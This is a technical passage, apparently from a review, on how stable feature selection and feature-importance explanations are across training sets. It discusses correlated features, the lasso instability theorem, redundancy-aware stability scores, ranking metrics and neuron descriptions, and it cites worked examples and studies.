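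In *From maps to models*, Sadil and Lindquist (2026) varied the sample size within one dataset. They used brain scans of 42,578 people in the UK Biobank, a British health study, to create simulated studies of 20 to 10,000 people. The pool was so large that two simulated studies of 1,000 people would share less than 3% of their participants.

The number of people a study needed depended on its question. As few as 40 could be enough to find which brain regions respond to a task, if the response was strong. Models that predict a person's traits from connections between regions typically needed hundreds or thousands of people to be stable. These models used ridge regression, which doesn't select features, so Sadil and Lindquist compared the models' weights and predictions instead. Their results therefore describe the stability of whole models and don't show how the stability of selected features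 changes with sample size.

### Predictions agree sooner than feature lists

Kim also measured prediction concordance by setting aside 100 patients, training 100 classifiers on random samples of the others, and comparing the classifiers' predictions of whether each held-out patient would stay relapse-free for five years.

| Training patients | Prediction concordance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 83.3% |
| 200 | 91.2% |
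| 300 | 94.6% |
| 500 | 96.5% |

With 300 patients, two classifiers agreed on about 95% of predictions. If the overlap between top-100 lists grew linearly, as Kim describes, it was only about 7% at that size. Classifiers can agree this often despite sharing few top genes because many genes carry similar information.

The overlap was measured on the top 100 genes, but the classifiers used every gene that passed a significance threshold, so the genes they used may have overlapped more or less than 7%. Patients shared between training sets would also have raised the classifiers' agreement, especially at the larger sizes. Even so, the classifiers agreed on 83% of predictions with 100 training patients, when few patients were shared and the top-100 lists had almost nothing in common.

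Kim concludes that the right sample size depends on the study's purpose. By these figures, 200 to 300 patients are enough to train classifiers that mostly agree, but a list of genes that another laboratory would largely reproduce may require thousands.

Classifiers can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. The lowest average error rate in the study, reached with 500 training patients, was 34.66%, compared with 50% for guessing. At that error rate, two classifiers that agree on 96% of patients must both be wrong about roughly a third of all patients.

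## When features can replace one another

A sparse method uses only a few of the candidate features. When many features carry similar information, it has several equally good choices, and small differences between training sets determine which it makes. In *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020) distinguish three causes of unstable selection: too few examples, highly similar features, and different sets of features that jointly contain the same information. They consider instability from too few examples a real fault. If a method only swaps one feature for a near-copy, they would call it stable, because it always selects the same information.

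### Two near-copies of one signal

Suppose features A and B are two laboratory tests for the same protein. Their correlation with each other is 0.99, and each has a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. In one training set, the measured correlations with the outcome happen to be 0.51 for A and 0.50 for B.

Suppose every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. A enters the model first because its correlation is higher, and on its own it gets a weight of 0.51 − λ. B enters only if its covariance with the remaining error is greater than λ. With λ = 0.1, that covariance is 0.50 − 0.99 × 0.41 = 0.094, so B gets no weight.

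In general, the lasso leaves B out if A's measured correlation with the outcome, *r*_A, exceeds B's by at least (1 − ρ)(*r*_A − λ), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. Here a gap of 0.004 is enough. Across training sets of 100 examples, this gap has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the lasso keeps only one of the features in about three-quarters of them, and that feature is equally likely to be A or B.

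Ridge regression penalizes squared weights, so splitting a weight between two features lowers the penalty. One weight of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the sum of squares, while two weights of 0.2 add only 0.08. The lasso's penalty is the same in both cases. The elastic net combines the two penalties, and it also keeps both features if the ridge part is large enough. The table compares the training set above with a second one in which the measured correlations are reversed. The ridge penalty is 0.1/2 times the sum of squared weights.

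| Method | Weights of A and B, first training set | Weights of A and B, second training set | Prediction concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.41 and 0 | 0 and 0.41 | 95.5% |
| Elastic net | 0.24 and 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.24 | 98.9% |
| Ridge | 0.29 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.29 | 99.2% |

Prediction concordance here is the share of new cases that both models place on the same side of the average, assuming normally distributed features. The two lasso models have no features in common, so their Jaccard and Dice scores are both 0, but their prediction concordance is more than 95%.

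Faletto and Bien (2022) prove a version of this result in *Cluster Stability Selection*. In their setting, the outcome depends on a hidden signal and a weaker, observed feature. Two equally good proxies for the hidden signal are also observed, each equal to the signal plus a little noise. As λ falls from a high value, features enter the lasso one at a time. With a probability that approaches 1 as the training set grows, one proxy enters first and the weaker feature enters second, ahead of the other proxy. Each proxy is equally likely to be first. The proof assumes that the proxies become closer copies as the training set grows, so which one enters first remains random however much data is added.

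### Many equally predictive gene lists

A year before estimating that stable gene lists need thousands of patients, Ein-Dor, Domany and co-authors investigated why published lists disagreed. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, they applied one method to one dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes, so differences between laboratories could not explain the results. They ranked the genes by their correlation with survival in 77 patients, built a classifier from the top 70 genes and tested it on the other 19.

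The researchers also built classifiers from lower-ranked genes in groups of 70. Seven of these classifiers predicted as well as the top 70, including one that used the genes ranked 701 to 770. They then repeated the analysis for 1,000 random divisions of the patients. In more than 70% of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked group matched or outperformed the top 70, and there were about four such groups on average.

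They gave three reasons: many genes correlate with survival, the differences between these correlations are small, and the correlations fluctuate strongly from one subset of patients to another. Of the 5,852 genes, 1,234 correlated with survival when the researchers allowed for 10% false discoveries. With 77 patients, the random error in a correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.1, while the significant genes had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Even a gene ranked around 1,000th had a real chance of reaching the top 70 in another subset. When the researchers drew the 77 patients with replacement, which reduces the overlap between training sets, two top-70 lists shared an average of only 12.2 genes.

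A few of the roughly 83 groups of genes could have matched the top 70 by luck, because with only 19 test patients each error changes the error rate by five percentage points. But if luck were the only reason, the successful groups would have been spread across the whole ranking, and all seven came from the first 770 genes. When the researchers shuffled the survival data, the classifiers were wrong about half the time, regardless of where their genes ranked.

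Near-copies explain only part of this instability. The data contained large clusters of similar genes, whose members could replace one another. But there was so much random error that a weaker gene could also displace a better one. Bommert and Rahnenführer attribute this second problem to having too few examples. The overlap between lists doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

### The theorem that sparse algorithms are not stable

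Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that a learning algorithm can't be both sparse and stable. Stability here is the uniform stability described earlier, where β limits how much removing one training example can change the loss on a test case and must shrink as the training set grows. The proof needs only a weak form of sparsity, in which at least one of the algorithm's best solutions gives no weight to one of two identical features.

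A single unusual example shows the problem for the lasso. Suppose that A and B are identical for every patient in a training set, and that the lasso gives a weight of 0.41 to whichever one it uses. Now add a patient for whom A is 0, B is 10 and the outcome is 0. A model that uses A predicts this patient perfectly, so the lasso uses A. Without this patient, a model that uses B is just as good on the training set, but it would predict 4.1 for the missing patient. Removing one example can therefore raise the error on that example from 0 to 4.1, however many ordinary patients remain. Always breaking ties in favour of A wouldn't help, because the unusual patient could instead have 10 for A and 0 for B.

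More generally, the lasso's β is at least as large as the worst error it could make with half as many features, and more data doesn't reduce that error. Ridge regression splits the weight between identical features, and its β shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, but it isn't sparse.

The theorem concerns prediction errors in the worst possible dataset, whereas a stability score measures the average agreement between feature sets when the training sets come from one source. If that source has a few strong features that are clearly different from one another, the lasso can select the same ones in every refit and score 1, even though the theorem applies to the lasso. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, which is about selecting features without exposing individual records, gives sufficient conditions for the lasso to be robust to small changes in the data. So the theorem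 doesn't imply that every short list of features is unreliable.

### Scores that give credit for similar features

Suppose C and D are a second pair of near-copies and there are two other candidate features. Four refits select {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. Two refits share 0.67 features on average, the same as if each had picked two of the six candidates at random. The Nogueira estimator is therefore 0, even though every refit selected one feature from each pair.

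Sechidis and colleagues correct for this with a table that gives the similarity of every pair of features. The similarities can be correlations, or 1 for pairs that the analyst treats as the same feature and 0 for other pairs. If the features form separate groups, the calculation counts how many features each refit selects from each group, then compares the variance of these counts with the variance under random selection. In the example, every refit selects one feature from each pair, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1.

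They used the score to compare two ways of selecting biomarkers in data from a trial with 1,217 lung cancer patients. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was more stable when they compared biomarkers by name. The other method, based on information theory, was more stable when they grouped biomarkers that described the same receptor, liver function or blood cell counts. They based these groups on medical knowledge, not on measured correlations. Grouping would suit an analyst who wants to claim that liver function matters, but not one who needs to know which liver test to order.

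A loose grouping can inflate the score. In a comparison on ten other datasets, Sechidis and colleagues treated two features as the same if their correlation was above 0.5. Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5 fall on the same side of their averages in only two-thirds of cases, compared with half for unrelated features. Suppose the 50 relevant features in the earlier example were related only this weakly instead of being interchangeable. A method that picks five of them at random would still have an ordinary corrected score of 0.05. If the analyst puts all 50 in one group, the score is 1, although the refits select substantially different information. The correction for chance doesn't prevent this inflation, because it assumes random selection from all 100 candidates.

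The score of Sechidis and colleagues can also be far too low. In *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, Hamer and Dupont describe two models that each get a quarter of their predictions from a group of identical features, a quarter from another feature they share, and half from features the other model doesn't use. They argue that the stability should be 0.5. But if one model uses a single member of the group and the other uses ten, the score is −4, because the number of features used from that group varies so much. On real biomedical data, they found that the score gave even lower values than the Nogueira estimator. Crediting similar features can only increase the overlap, but it also changes the variance and the chance correction, so ignoring redundancy doesn't always underestimate stability.

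Bommert and Rahnenführer limit the credit for similar features by matching them one to one. A feature in one set can match at most one feature in the other, and only if their similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. Suppose one refit selects A and another selects three near-copies of A. An older score reaches its maximum of 1, because every feature has a similar partner in the other set. One-to-one matching allows only one pair, so the score is 1/√(1 × 3), or about 0.58, before correction for chance.

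The two research groups disagree about whether the score should be 0.58 or 1. Bommert and Rahnenführer want a lower score when one set is much more redundant than the other, since redundancy can cause overfitting. Hamer and Dupont think the number of copies shouldn't matter if the group as a whole contributes equally to both models. The first view suits someone who will use the list of features, for example to decide what to measure, and the second suits someone who wants to know what information the models rely on.

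None of these scores accounts for every kind of redundancy. If savings equal income minus spending, then income and spending give a model exactly the same information as income and savings, even if spending and savings aren't similar. Bommert and Rahnenführer note that existing scores count swapping one pair for the other as instability.

### Weighting features by importance

Hamer and Dupont (2021), in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure*, count each feature according to its importance. They rescale the importance values to have the same total in every refit. In a linear model, a feature's importance is its share of the total absolute weight. To score two refits, they add up the smaller of the two importance values for each shared feature and correct the sum for chance.

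Weighting features by importance prevents minor features from making an unstable model look stable. In one example, each model uses 20 features, and the 15 most frequently selected account for only about a quarter of the total importance. The Nogueira estimator is 0.72, but the weighted score is 0.21. In another example, every refit selects the same features but gives them very different importance, and the score falls from 1 to 0.53.

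This score still counts two features as the same only if they have the same name. The two lasso models in the table above share no importance, while the elastic net models share 77% of theirs. In Hamer and Dupont's simulations, the weighted score fell for the lasso as groups of correlated features grew, but stayed roughly constant for a variant that selects whole groups.

In their work on correlated features, Hamer and Dupont propose a stability score that uses both the importance of features and the similarity between them. A feature in one refit can share its importance with several features in the other, and each shared amount counts in proportion to the similarity. An optimization program finds the way of sharing importance that gives the highest total. On a gene dataset with 31 examples, the Nogueira estimator ranged from 0.06 to 0.24 for the selection methods they tried, while the new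 score ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. They conclude that correlated genes caused much of the apparent instability.

That is plausible, but the new score isn't corrected for chance. With 31 examples, measured correlations between unrelated features have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The score ignores the sign of each correlation and uses the arrangement with the highest total, so two random gene lists would score well above 0. Comparing the 0.70 with scores for random lists of the same length would show how much of it reflects consistent selection.

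### Selecting clusters instead of single features

Near-copies are also a problem for stability selection, which keeps only features with a high selection frequency. If the lasso picks one of ten equally good proxies at random in each refit, each proxy has a selection frequency of about 10%, so stability selection may reject all ten even though every refit used one of them.

Faletto and Bien demonstrate this with simulated data containing 200 examples and 100 features. Ten features are proxies that correlate at 0.9 with a hidden signal, ten have a weak effect of their own, and 80 are noise. Any one proxy would be more useful for prediction than any non-proxy feature, but the proxies had lower selection frequencies than many of the weak features. For most model sizes, this made stability selection's predictions substantially worse.

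Their remedy, cluster stability selection, records how often the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster. The ten proxies would then have a combined frequency near 100%. For each cluster that passes the cutoff, the procedure can replace its features with a weighted average, giving more weight to members that the lasso selected more often.

The analyst has to know the clusters beforehand or estimate them from the data, and the method works best when the features in a cluster are proxies for one signal. Large, loose clusters have an unfair advantage, because selecting at least one of many features is easy. If the lasso independently selects each of 20 unrelated, useless features 5% of the time, it selects at least one of them 64% of the time. A cluster of these features would pass a cutoff of 0.6, although none would pass by itself. Comparing each cluster with random groups of the same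 size would help detect this problem.

A simpler and very common suggestion is to keep only one feature from each correlated group. If the analyst does this once, before the refits, A can no longer alternate with B and the stability score will probably rise. But the analyst has removed B from the comparison, so the higher score is not evidence that A is better.

### Prediction and claims about particular features

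If a model is used only for prediction, switching between features that are near-copies may do no harm, as long as they stay that similar. But if a hospital replaces the equipment for test A and not for test B, the two models may start to disagree, as they did about the unusual patient in the argument for the theorem.

The choice between such features matters much more when researchers want to know which gene to target with a drug. Suppose gene A makes a tumour grow, and gene B is active whenever A is but has no effect on the tumour. The two genes predict survival equally well, but blocking B would not slow the tumour. Grouping them when measuring stability can show that the method consistently selects one or the other, but not which one makes the tumour grow.

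A method might consistently select the same gene even if that gene is only a proxy for a hidden signal. Faletto and Bien show that a good proxy can predict better than an observed feature that directly affects the outcome.

In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Domany and co-authors recommend choosing candidates for new treatments from the long list of genes related to survival, rather than treating the top 70 as the main candidates. The seven alternative classifiers included many genes with known links to cancer. The examples they list, such as NRAS, which ranked 260th, were all outside the top 70.

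*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) suggests reporting several stable models and naming the features that can substitute for one another. For the two pairs of near-copies above, a researcher would list all four models, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}, and state that A and B can replace each other, as can C and D. Someone who only needs predictions could use any of the four models, while scientists looking for a cause would know to test both features in each pair.

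## Stability of rankings and importance scores

Ridge regression and random forests score every feature instead of selecting some, and analysts often average SHAP values over many cases to get one score per feature. Researchers compare the scores, the rankings or the top-ranked features to see how they change between refits.

### Comparing weights, rankings and top-K lists

Cosine similarity compares the lists of feature weights from two refits. Its numerator is the sum of the products of each feature's two weights. Its denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and −1 if it is a negative multiple.

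Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation between two rankings. If there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*d*(*d*² − 1))

Average overlap compares only the top *K* features of two rankings. At each depth from 1 to *K*, the analyst calculates the share of features the two rankings have in common up to that depth, then averages these shares. A disagreement near the top therefore lowers the score more than one further down.

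These scores can differ widely for the same two refits:

| Weight | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Refit 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

No weight changes by more than 0.04, and the cosine similarity is 0.996. But the top three features change from A, B and C to A, D and E, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.20. The two rankings share 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of their features at depths 1, 2 and 3, so the average overlap is 0.61. Four features move by two places each, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 96/210, or 0.54.

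Spearman correlation weights changes at the bottom of a ranking as heavily as changes at the top. For example, in a ranking of 100 features, the top ten might stay fixed while the other 90 are randomly ordered, or the top ten might be randomly ordered while the other 90 stay fixed.

| | Spearman correlation | Average overlap of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 fixed, other 90 random | 0.27 | 1.00 |
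| Top 10 random, other 90 fixed | 0.999 | 0.55 |

Someone who reads only the first ten features would want the first method, although its Spearman correlation is far lower.

Cosine similarity and average overlap also need a comparison with chance, as set scores do. Importance scores are usually positive, so even unrelated lists of scores have a cosine similarity well above zero. If two refits gave many features random scores between 0 and 1, their cosine similarity would be about 0.75. The average overlap of two random rankings is (*K* + 1)/(2*d*), which is 0.28 for the top ten of 20 features.

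Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found stable weights alongside unstable top-*K* lists in real data. They used ridge regression to predict a small language model's tendency to refuse each prompt. The predictors were 75 features, which are interpretable patterns in the model's internal activity. They repeated the regression on three random samples of 2,000 harmful prompts.

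The cosine similarity between the weights was 0.788 to 0.808. The Jaccard similarity of the five largest weights ranged from 0.25 to 0.67, so two lists shared between two and four of their five features. This agreement was far above chance, since two random lists would share one-third of a feature on average, but one list could still omit most of the features in another. The samples came from a pool of 5,500 harmful prompts and shared about 36% of their prompts on average, so samples with no prompts in common would probably agree less. Habibi and colleagues conclude that broad claims about the direction of the weights are relatively stable, while the rank and size of individual weights are not.

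### Importance rankings on 26 datasets

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* compared rankings on a much larger scale, with 13 datasets for classification and 13 for regression. The smallest had 7 features and the largest 13,244. The methods fell into four groups:

- linear models, including the lasso, ridge regression and linear support vector machines
- decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors
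- several ways of tracing a neural network's output back to its inputs
- permutation importance and Shapley values, which work with any model

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when the analyst shuffles one feature's values. For each method and dataset, the researchers made 100 random splits, trained on 70% of the examples, and calculated how much the top ten features overlapped between runs, on average.

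Most stability scores were low. On one DNA dataset, permutation importance applied to a random forest scored above 0.9 and every other method scored below 0.3. Ridge scored 0.81 on a dataset of gene activity in tumours but 0.22 on the DNA dataset. Random forests and permutation importance applied to them were the most stable on average, while Shapley values and the neural network methods were the least stable. No method was the most stable on every dataset, and simple models such as single trees were not reliably more stable than complicated ones.

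The scores were low even though any two training sets shared 70% of their examples on average, which is strong evidence of instability. The result is weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because the researchers trained the classification networks for only two passes through the data.

The scores rose with *K*, which the study attributes to longer lists containing more noise features. But the expected overlap between random rankings also rises with *K*, especially when there are few features. On the wine dataset, which has 13, random rankings would have an average overlap of 0.42 for the top ten. Most methods scored about 0.9 there, well above chance. However, the study singles out four datasets for higher stability in regression, and three of them, including wine, have 13 features or fewer, so chance may explain part of the difference between regression and classification.

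The researchers also looked for a link between accuracy and stability. They fitted a line across methods for each dataset and a line across datasets for each method. After correcting for multiple tests, they found a significant slope for two datasets in each task but for no method. In one of these four datasets, the slope was due to neural networks that did badly on both measures. The researchers found no general link, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. Each method's line was fitted to at most 13 datasets, and in regression all of these lines seemed to slope upwards.

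Models that made similar predictions did not always rank features similarly, just as they did not always select the same features. Support vector machines and ridge classifiers agreed on 92% of predictions, but the average overlap between their ten top-ranked features was 0.34.

### Spread and shift

Suppose an analyst trains many models on separate training sets of the same size. Their importance scores can differ from the large-sample explanation, which is what the same method would give with unlimited data, in two ways. The scores can vary around their own average, and that average can be in the wrong place. Call the typical distance from the average the spread, and the distance between the average and the large-sample explanation the shift. Then

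average squared distance from the large-sample explanation = spread² + shift²

The average squared distance between two refitted models is 2 × spread², regardless of the shift. Scores that compare refitted models with one another therefore measure only the spread.

For example, suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome equals A plus random noise. A, B and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1. An analyst fits ridge regression by minimizing the sum of squared errors plus 100 times the sum of squared weights. As the amount of data grows without limit, the penalty becomes negligible, and the weights approach 1 for A and 0 for B.

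| Training set size | Average weight of A | Average weight of B | Spread | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

With 100 examples, two refits have a cosine similarity of about 0.995, but both wrongly give B nearly as much weight as A. With 1,000 examples, the spread is the same and the shift has almost halved. An analyst who looked only at stability would see little benefit from the extra data. Plotting the average weights against the training set size would reveal the problem, because the averages keep changing as the data grows.

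Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, treat the two as separate requirements. They classify sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. A small language model turns each sentence into 4,096 numbers, which they compress to ten before fitting a penalized logistic regression. To measure a word's importance, they delete it and calculate how far the sentence moves relative to the boundary between classes.

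They report that explanations were stable across training sets of equal size and converged quickly to the large-sample explanation. With 30 training sentences, the classifier was as accurate as GPT-4. Part of the stability may come from the compression. In their accuracy tests, they calculate it from all the sentences, so it doesn't change with the training set.

An explanation that converges as the sample grows can still be wrong, because it is only the limit of one method. Buckmann and Hill therefore also compared the importance scores with their own word-by-word annotations of 30 sentences.

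### What changes between runs

How much rankings and importance scores vary between runs depends on what the analyst changes. Two runs can differ in their training examples, the model's random seed, the cases used to calculate importance, or the random numbers used by the explanation method. A high stability score when one of these varies doesn't imply a high score when another does.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, varied only the explanation method's random numbers. They explained 50 cases from each of four datasets, running every method 50 times per case on the same model. The methods included SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of the case. For each pair of features, they compared the two sets of 50 importance scores. Their separability measure is 1 if the two distributions don't overlap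 and 0 if they are identical.

On two of the datasets, SHAP scored a constant 1 for neighbouring features in the ranking because it used so many random samples that its values were practically the same in every run. This shows that the analyst used enough samples, but it is no evidence about a model trained on new data, because there was only one model. Conti and colleagues also point out that a completely unfaithful method can get a perfect score. For example, a program that used each feature's column number as its importance would get one.

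In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) compared how much feature rankings change when an explanation method is rerun on the same model and when the model is retrained. They used a breast cancer dataset with 569 examples and 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and called a pair unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. When they explained one fixed neural network 20 times with an approximate version of SHAP, 47 pairs were unstable. Using more background cases in the approximation cut this to 18. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 pairs were unstable.

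They also tried to separate the sources of variation for XGBoost. With 50 models that differed in seed and in how the data were split into training and test sets, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. With a fixed test set, the number fell to 102 (23%). They attribute the difference to the test cases used to calculate importance. But the second experiment also gave every model the same training data, so it doesn't separate the effect of the test cases from that of the training data.

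Another of their experiments is more informative, because it varied the seed and the training examples separately:

| What varied | Unstable pairs | Average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, with the same training data | 67 | 0.393 |
| Training data, with the same seed | 45 | 0.459 |

The instability from new data was smaller by both of these measures, although Caraker and colleagues describe it as "comparable or greater". Only the highest flip rate for any single pair was greater. The training sets shared about 80% of their examples, so training sets with no overlap would probably cause more flips. When only the seed varied, 67 pairs were unstable here and 102 in the earlier experiment, so the counts also depend on other settings.

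XGBoost uses its seed to choose random subsets of examples and features for each tree. When the researchers turned this sampling off, all 50 models gave identical rankings, so an analyst who tested stability by changing the seed would have reported a perfect score.

### An impossibility theorem for rankings

The same paper proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models disagree about the order of a pair of features. Caraker and colleagues define the three properties as follows:

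- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair.

The proof considers two models, one that gives feature A more importance than feature B and one that gives B more. A complete ranking has to put one feature ahead of the other, say A. A stable ranking puts A ahead for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

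"Stable" has a much stricter meaning here than in the rest of the literature. If 999 of 1,000 refits agree on every pair and one refit swaps A and B, any stability score will be close to perfect, but the theorem still applies. It rules out perfect agreement but does not limit how close to perfect a stability score can be.

The theorem assumes only that some models rank the two features in opposite orders. The paper argues that such models must exist if the features are correlated and the training method treats them alike. In this argument, each feature has a 50% chance of ranking first, which also requires the two features to be interchangeable in the data. The paper's own results show that correlation alone is not enough. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age was about three times as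 important. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order 48% of the time, while another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so 2% of the time.

Two uncorrelated features that are equally useful will also swap places in the ranking from one training set to the next, even though the paper lists zero correlation as a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

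Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features flipped order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and a single unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count, so the 68% doesn't mean that most rankings are unreliable.

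The researchers recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features can't be told apart. Reporting ties gives up completeness. For the two measures of tumour size, averaging reduced the flip rate slowly, from 45% for single models to 30% for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because the researchers had only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. Averaging over seeds also can't remove the variation that would come from new training data.

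### Changing the explanation method or the score

Measured stability depends on the explanation method, even when the models stay the same. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 41% of feature pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* found the opposite order, with permutation importance more stable than Shapley values on average. The two studies used different datasets and scores. The first counted flips among all feature pairs, while the second considered only the top ten features. Permutation importance is close to zero for most unimportant features, so their order is largely random. This would produce many flips but have little effect on a top-ten list, which may explain part of the disagreement.

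Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that the choice of explanation method can change which model looks most stable. They trained three image classifiers to recognize lung diseases in chest X-rays. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both map the image regions that influenced a prediction, but they combine the model's internal signals differently. For each classifier, Elangovan and Ting compared the maps from an early and a late stage of training, using only the 2,430 images that all three classifiers labelled correctly at both stages.

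Their main score is the Jaccard similarity of the highlighted regions. They also calculated the Pearson correlation between the full maps.

| Classifier | Jaccard, LayerCAM | Jaccard, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

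By Jaccard similarity, InceptionV3 is the most stable with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting call it. The choice of score makes a bigger difference, because with both explanation methods ResNet50V2 has the lowest Jaccard similarity but the highest correlation. A claim that one classifier gives more stable explanations is therefore incomplete without the score and the explanation method.

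The experiment compares two maps for each classifier, both from the same training run, before and after the researchers allowed more of its layers to change. It therefore doesn't measure stability across training sets. Some of the difference between the maps could come from useful learning. To find out whether the classifiers would rank in the same order with new training data, the researchers would have to train each one several times on different samples.

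### Descriptions of neurons

Neural networks usually have many more weights than the models discussed so far, and training can reach many different solutions. In the breast cancer experiments, 87% of pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost.

How unstable a network's explanations look depends on how much researchers change the network. Caraker and colleagues also ranked the words in ten sentences by how much attention a small language model paid to them. When they added random noise to the model's attention weights, the order of 88% of neighbouring word pairs flipped in more than 10% of the variants. When they instead fine-tuned the model with five different seeds, 14.5% of pairs flipped that often. The noise was about 20 times as large as the changes from fine-tuning, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of how rankings change under ordinary retraining.

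Other researchers explain the parts inside a network, such as neurons, which are units that respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. A common way to describe a neuron is to show the network a collection of images, called a probing dataset, and calculate how closely the neuron's activity follows the presence of each concept, such as "cat". The concept with the highest similarity becomes the description. A different probing dataset may lead to a different description of the same neuron.

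*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) measures this instability with bootstrap samples of the probing dataset. Its procedure gives each neuron a set of possible concepts instead of a single description, with a guaranteed probability that the set contains the correct concept. If several concepts match a neuron about equally well, the set can include all of them, much like a tie in a ranking.

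They also prove how far measured similarities can be from their true values. Suppose the similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. If there are |*C*| candidate concepts and *n* probing images, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured accuracy is within

√(ln(2|*C*|/δ) / (2*n*))

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a probability of 95%, this is 0.023. The chosen concept's true accuracy is then at most 0.046 below that of the best concept. Concepts closer together than that can still change places between probing datasets, and halving the margin takes four times as many images.

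In simulations, accuracy converged faster than the four other similarity measures tested, including for rare concepts. But fast convergence doesn't make it a good measure, because it can barely distinguish a rare concept the neuron detects from one that is absent. In the paper's rare-concept example, the neuron is active on 5% of images and the concept appears in one image in 1,000. The neuron responds to 90% of those appearances, and its accuracy for the concept is 0.9508. A concept that never appeared would score 0.9500.

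The network stays fixed throughout this procedure, so the results apply to new probing images and not to retraining. Stability under retraining would be harder to test for neurons than for features in a data table. A table's columns keep their meaning in every refit, but the neuron in a given position may detect cats in one network and wheels in the next. Researchers would first have to match neurons across networks, and a poor match would look the same as an unstable description.

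## Whether a more stable method is a better one

Researchers often treat a higher stability score as a reason to prefer a method. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A method that finds the features that really matter will find them again in a new sample.
2. Method A has a higher stability score than method B.
3. Therefore A is better than B at finding the features that matter.

A more stable method is not necessarily a better one. A method that finds the right features will select similar features across training sets, but this agreement can have other causes. Two of them are shared training data and long lists of features, which an analyst can deal with by using disjoint training sets, fixing the number of features and correcting for chance. But a method may also favor certain features regardless of the labels, and none of these precautions removes that preference.

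A method that finds the right information may still pick a different one of several nearly identical features each time, and small studies may each find a different part of a long list of relevant genes. A low stability score therefore doesn't prove that a method selects irrelevant features.

### A rule that ignores the data

A rule that always selects the first ten columns of the table has Jaccard, Dice and chance-corrected scores of 1, provided that there are more than ten columns. Every refit gives the same result, so the confidence interval has zero width. Using disjoint training sets or data from another hospital doesn't lower the scores, as long as the columns are in the same order.

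The formulas are meant to give identical feature sets the maximum score. The table of refits contains no information about the answers the model should predict, so a score calculated from it alone can't measure whether the features are useful. A list of ten genes that stays the same in every refit scores 1, whether an expert chose it after decades of research or it was drawn at random.

A method can also become more stable by ignoring the data for only half of its choices. Suppose a method selects ten of 100 features, and two refits share three on average, so the corrected score is (3 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 0.22. An analyst then keeps only the method's top five features and fills the other five places with the same arbitrary columns every time. If the top-five lists still share 30% of their features, two refits have 6.5 features in common on average, and the score rises to 0.61.

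### Genes with outliers

Haury and colleagues found that two of the gene selection methods they tested on breast cancer data were more stable than random selection but chose genes that were worse for prediction. One method ranks genes by relative entropy and the other by Bhattacharyya distance, which both measure how much a gene's distribution differs between two groups of patients.

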